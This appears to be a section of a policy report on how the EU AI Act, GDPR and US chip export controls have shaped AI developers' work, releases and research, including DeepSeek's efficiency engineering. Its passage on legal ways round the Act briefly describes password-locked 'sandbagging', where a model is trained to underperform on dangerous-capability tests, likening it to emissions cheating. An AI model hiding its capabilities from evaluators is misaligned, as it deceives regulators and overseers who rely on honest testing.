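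Interviewees' interests can affect what they tell researchers. Hacker and colleagues held their interviews shortly before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, when companies had a good chance of getting deadlines moved, and several asked for that. But many spoke under their company's name and would not want to sound hostile to safety. *Voices from the Frontline*, an academic study based on interviews with 21 companies, also found a positive overall opinion of the Act, along with requests for more staff, more information and finer-grained rules.

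### From a rule to an engineering decision

Interviews are better than surveys at showing how a rule affects the people who build a product. A small legal technology firm told Hacker and colleagues that new developments now have to go through "an additional loop through compliance and legal review". If that review added a week to a four-week release cycle, the firm would release about 10 updates a year instead of 13. A firm that updates every 13 weeks would lose only about one update every four years. If reviews take the same time whatever the size of the update, they encourage larger, less frequent releases.

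Compliance also takes engineers' time. At the German medical software company Tiplu, a machine-learning developer with an interest in regulation had spent about a year and a half helping to work out what the Act meant for the firm. Large companies have legal departments to do this work, but a small one may have to take the time from product development. Other firms change little. Empion, which makes recruitment software, considers documentation part of good engineering and had already built testing and transparency into its system. The bank N26 estimated that about 90% of the conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements) overlaps with German banking rules it already follows. It mainly complains about having to document the same things twice.

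The choice of base model is a clearer case of steering. A legal technology firm said it has no real insight into how open-source models were trained, which makes it very hard to show compliance in high-risk uses. Such a developer has a reason to buy a documented commercial model instead. The Act exempts open models from documentation duties to encourage them, but this may make them less attractive for the products the Act regulates most heavily.

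Uncertainty about a rule can change a firm's decisions even when the rule itself would not. One firm that adapts a model to each country's law did not know when its version would count as a new model. Under the Commission's one-third test, an ordinary fine-tuned version is unlikely to count as one, but a firm that doesn't know this may do less fine-tuning.

Customers' uncertainty about the law also affects developers. Tiplu sells a tool that helps write medical letters and is not a medical device. Hospitals have begun to require in their tenders that such a product meet every law that may apply to it, now and in the future, which no supplier can promise with confidence. The entrepreneur Carsten Kraus described a small customer that might want a camera to watch a worker's facial expression and stop a machine before an accident happens. Kraus said such customers don't know whether this is legal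 in the EU. The EU bans inferring emotions at work, except for safety reasons, so a customer that backs out may be giving up a legal product.

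## What AI developers have done under the rules

A company can exaggerate in a survey without consequence, but public records show what it published, signed, withdrew and released. Few of these records cover research directly. A change in them may mean that a rule altered what a company works on, or only its paperwork, its launch dates or where it sells its products.

### Mentions of the Act on Hugging Face

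If the AI Act had changed how small developers work, some sign of it should appear on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) collected every public repository created there up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. A repository holds a model, a dataset or a small application, and most have a card, a page where the owner describes the contents. They searched about 4.2 million cards, a million discussions and more than 70 million notes on changes for the Act's various names, and two of them classified each match by hand. The search for "AIA" produced 1,400 false matches, many from work on Arosi, a language whose code is "aia".

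Only 1,394 cards, about one in 3,000, mentioned the Act. About four in five of these contained a statement on compliance or responsibility, usually a sentence or a paragraph long. Some owners declared that their model complied, and others told European users that they were responsible for complying. Hardly any explained how they had complied. The Act also came up in 41 discussions. In 15 of them someone alleged a violation, but one user had started ten of these, and in three cases other people reported that user as spam.

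An owner who doesn't mention the Act on a card may still be following it. A developer can publish a copyright policy without naming the Act, and many models on the site are probably too small or too specialised for the general-purpose duties. The study also left out private repositories and text in other languages. But Mojica-Hanke and colleagues note that statements about the GDPR are common by comparison. The Act has led to a little new work on the site, with over a hundred cards describing tools such as compliance checkers and risk classifiers, but otherwise it has mostly added a few lines of text to cards.

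One company, Stability AI, did withdraw two versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, partly to tidy up its range and partly to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements for the EU AI Act in 2026". It probably had in mind Article 50, which since August 2026 has required systems that generate images, sound, video or text to mark their output in a machine-readable form. Adding such marks to an old model takes work and earns little. Both versions dated from 2022 and the company had already released successors, so withdrawing them did not change what it was developing.

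Nine cards include a claim that the Act, or part of it, doesn't apply. One owner argued that a model was not general-purpose because "the Act's GPAI classification threshold targets models trained with more than 10^23 FLOPs". That figure is the Commission's rule of thumb, not a threshold in the Act. The owner may have been right about this model, but the way people use a model can still create duties even if the general-purpose rules don't cover it. Mistakes like this could also steer research, because developers respond to the rule they believe exists. Nothing on the card suggests that the owner chose the model's size to stay under the supposed threshold.

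### Who signed the Code of Practice

Most of the largest Western developers signed the EU's voluntary Code. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that the Commission announced about 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. The page gives no reason for the difference.

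Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers catastrophic risks, and called the copyright provisions an over-reach. One reason may be that rules on training data affect every model a company trains, while a developer that already tests for dangerous abilities has less to change under the safety chapter. No large Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, is on the list of signatories.

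Signing the EU's Code of Practice is weak evidence that a company changed anything, because the Code largely describes what companies already do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched its safety measures with practices that companies had already adopted. Companies also had an incentive to sign, since signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

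OpenAI gave one of the fuller accounts of its response in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before enforcement began. The statement says that the company has strengthened its approach in line with the EU framework, but most of the measures it lists are older. OpenAI had tested models before release and published reports on them for years, and its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules on severe risks, dates from 2023.

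In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its public summary for the Code. The framework sorts models into three tiers for each of three kinds of risk. A model in the top tier for hacking, for example, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Under the framework, OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless it adds safeguards.

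The framework differs from OpenAI's earlier rules in at least two ways that are relevant to research. It covers some internal uses of a model, where the risk is that the model evades human oversight. It also covers harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that the Code requires signatories to examine. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, so the Code seems to have led the company to add the subject back to its list. The effect on research looks small so far. OpenAI describes its work on manipulation as exploratory, has set no tiers for it, and thinks monitoring after release may address such risks better than testing beforehand.

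The same document serves as OpenAI's safety framework under California's law, so it can't be credited to the EU alone. It uses California's threshold for severe harm, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident.

Rules on marking AI-generated content are more likely to have steered innovation. OpenAI combines labels in a file's metadata with SynthID, a hidden watermark that Google developed, because a label can vanish when someone copies the file. OpenAI has extended this work from images to sound and is working on text. Text is harder to mark because it contains far less data in which to hide a signal, and a light edit may remove it. Companies have little commercial reason to solve this problem, so a rule that requires marking probably leads them to do the research sooner.

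On the day enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had assessed 39 of the summaries of training data that providers must publish and counted 20 as still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). Its researchers found the summaries from Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident. The duty to publish could change the data that companies use mainly by helping authors ask for payment, but a summary won't help authors who can't find it.

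Privacy policies also say little about the AI Act. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found the GDPR's vocabulary throughout the policies of language-model providers, but only Mistral referred explicitly to the AI Act, and only in a supplementary document. This difference partly reflects the choice of document, since a privacy policy is a more natural place to discuss data protection law than the AI Act.

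### Products that reach Europe late

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. Meta's chatbots had reached the EU 18 months after the United States. Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results, had arrived nine months late and in only eight member states.

Companies have blamed several EU laws for delays, not only rules on AI. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) linked Apple's delays to the Digital Markets Act, Meta's to the GDPR and OpenAI's to the AI Act. The Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, requires them, among other things, to let rival products work with theirs. A company that builds AI deeply into its phones therefore has to consider whether it must open the same functions to competitors. The GDPR matters most when a company trains AI on personal data.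 In June 2024, Meta paused a plan to train on Europeans' public posts at the request of the Irish data protection regulator.

ChatGPT's voice mode, which responds to a speaker's tone, launched in the EU in October 2024, about a month after its general release in America. This is the usual example of the AI Act delaying a product, because the Act bans inferring emotions at work and in schools. The Act may not have caused the delay, though, as the ban did not apply until more than three months after the EU launch.

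*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, is the most systematic study of late releases. GovAI collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All four companies: releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
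| Meta alone | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delay to the highest-ranked model of the day | 71 days, once | None |

The 71-day delay applied to the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Software developers in Europe could build on the model from the first day, so companies there lost much less than they would have from 71 days without it.

GovAI counted 68 delays or non-releases, apparently treating the EU and the UK as separate cases. It tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the main regulatory cause. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more obstacles than those that handle text. The UK has similar data protection law but had fewer delays. GovAI thinks this is probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain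 how it applied to language models.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period it studied, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. The researchers cautioned that enforcement could create barriers later, as Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*.

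Delays became rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the companies neither delayed nor withheld any publicly released model in the EU or the UK. If they released 30 models in those months, and each still had an 11% chance of arriving late in the EU, the chance of all 30 arriving on time would be only about 3%. So the improvement is probably real, unless they released far fewer models.

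The weak point of GovAI's count is that the reasons come from public sources, often the companies themselves. Many European policymakers suspect that companies hold products back to make a political point, according to CEPA, an American think tank. A company that isn't ready to launch in 24 languages may also find it convenient to blame EU rules. If so, even 56 is too high. The count could also be too low, because it can't include models that developers redesigned before release to avoid trouble in Europe.

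By 2026 American security policy had become a larger obstacle. Companies released some models only to selected organisations, and GovAI reports that US export controls on AI models led Anthropic to pull the widely available Fable and the restricted version of Mythos. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency gained access to Mythos 5 three months after the first partners. These limits follow from what the models can do, not from any European rule.

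Almost all of these changes affect when and where models are released. Meta built the same Llama 4 whether or not Europeans could download it. Training data may be the exception, because the GDPR can bar a company from using a source. A developer that can't use Europeans' posts has to find other text or do without, which changes how it trains a model but probably not what kind of model it trains.

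### Legal ways round the Act

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) classifies lawful tactics that a company could use to save money while defeating the purpose of the AI Act. The tactics fall into three tiers: escaping the Act altogether, fitting into one of its exemptions, and moving into a category with lighter duties. The table gives some of the paper's examples and the change each would bring about.

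| Aim | Tactic | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Escape the Act | A person outside the EU reads the system's output and passes on a decision, so that no AI output reaches Europe | Staffing and place |
| Escape the Act | Training takes place outside the EU, where the reach of EU copyright law is uncertain | Place |
| Use an exemption | A company calls commercial work "research" until it is ready to sell the result | Paperwork |
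| Use an exemption | A company publishes a model that is too expensive for others to run | What it publishes |
| Lighter category | A company markets a tool for schools as a general-purpose model | Marketing |
| Lighter category | A developer distils a small model from a large one to stay below 10^25 FLOP | Research |
| Lighter category | A customer adapts a model through written prompts instead of fine-tuning it, and so avoids becoming a provider | Engineering |

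Several of these tactics may fail in court. The Act's recitals were written partly to stop companies from serving Europeans through foreign systems, and a judge may not care that a person relayed the answer. Andrš warned that keeping a model in-house is not a safe way to avoid the rules either. Yew and colleagues also list "sandbagging", in which a developer trains a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities unless it receives a password. Other researchers have shown that this works on large language models. It resembles the software Volkswagen used to cheat on emissions tests, and a regulator would surely treat it as cheating too.

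Most of the listed ways to avoid the rules would leave research as it is, but avoidance can redirect research. Yew and colleagues give an example from farming. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to cause mutations, which gave them crops with similar qualities that the rules didn't cover. The equivalent in AI would be heavy investment in distillation, or in training spread over so many devices that nobody can measure the total computation. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that loopholes sometimes lead to innovations that benefit society, and cheaper small models could be one.

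Claims that developers are avoiding the EU AI Act are mostly hypotheses. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance by mid-2025. Since then, nobody appears to have published evidence that training runs cluster just below 10^25 FLOP, or that a developer moved computation elsewhere to keep it from being counted. This lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because companies seldom disclose their training compute and the Commission has been able to fine them only since August 2026.

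Evidence of clustering would be hard to interpret even if it appeared. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, so the formula for training compute gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU's threshold, for a model that competed with the best American ones of its day. DeepSeek already had a reason to economise without a European rule, because it had trouble getting chips.

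### American chip limits and Chinese research

The American limits on chip sales to China are a second test of whether regulation can steer AI innovation, and so far a stronger one than the AI Act, because they deprived developers of chips they needed. If the theory of directed technical change is right, a chip shortage should make research on using fewer chips more rewarding.

The limits also led Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to design a chip that fell below one of them. The first rules, of October 2022, covered a chip only if it exceeded both a limit on calculating power and a limit on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia's H800, made for Chinese customers, did AI arithmetic as fast as the H100 sold elsewhere, but its link to neighbouring chips ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. A year later the US government dropped the condition about links, which brought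 the H800 under the rules.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. According to its technical report, the final run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure excludes earlier research and experiments. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model made of many specialised parts, only a few of which work on each token. The parts sit on different chips that must constantly exchange data, so slow links between chips hurt this design more than most.

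Suppose that in each training step, a chip calculates for 10 milliseconds and sends 2 gigabytes of data. Sending takes 2.2 milliseconds on the fast link and 5 on the slow link. If the chip sends only after it finishes calculating, the step takes 12.2 milliseconds on the fast link and 15 on the slow one, about 23% longer. If it can send while it calculates, the step takes 10 milliseconds on either link.

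DeepSeek's engineers arranged much of this overlap. They also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic, and limited each token to experts on at most four machines. In a 2025 paper, they wrote that Nvidia had cut the H800's link speed to comply with export regulation, and described designs that work within the lower speed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

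Chinese laboratories might well have turned to efficiency without the chip controls. Google's researchers were training large mixture-of-experts models in 2021, before the controls, and Mistral, which faced no such limit on its chips, released a well-known one in 2023. DeepSeek's other main saving, a method that shrinks the memory a model needs while it answers, lowers the cost of serving every customer, which any company would want. American developers also work hard on making models cheaper. A laboratory with unrestricted chips would have had least reason to invent DeepSeek's techniques for reducing traffic between chips, but these are engineering refinements within a design that others had already chosen. The controls probably made DeepSeek pursue efficiency sooner and harder, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that they caused the turn to efficiency.

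The effect of the chip export controls on the amount of research is even harder to judge. A laboratory with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, and the best ideas may come only after many failed ones. Nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have found with more chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called the controls a failure that spurred on Chinese competitors, but his company lost sales because of them.

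The move towards Huawei's chips is a clearer change of direction. Engineers have to rewrite and tune software written for Nvidia's chips before it runs well on Huawei's Ascend chips, and few would do this if they could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted. Results have been uneven. In 2025 Huawei's own researchers reported training a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips. That August, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training, while still using Huawei's to run the model. Running a model is easier to move to different chips than training it, because it needs less constant exchange of data among thousands of chips.

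Both the American rules and the Chinese government contributed to this move. The government wanted domestic chips long before 2022 and has since discouraged companies from buying some of Nvidia's. Huawei announced its first Ascend AI chips in 2018. But despite the government's policy of self-sufficiency, most Chinese developers kept using better foreign chips while they could buy them freely, so the American controls very likely made the move happen sooner and on a larger scale. The controls steered Chinese research towards a rival supply of hardware, which Washington did not want.
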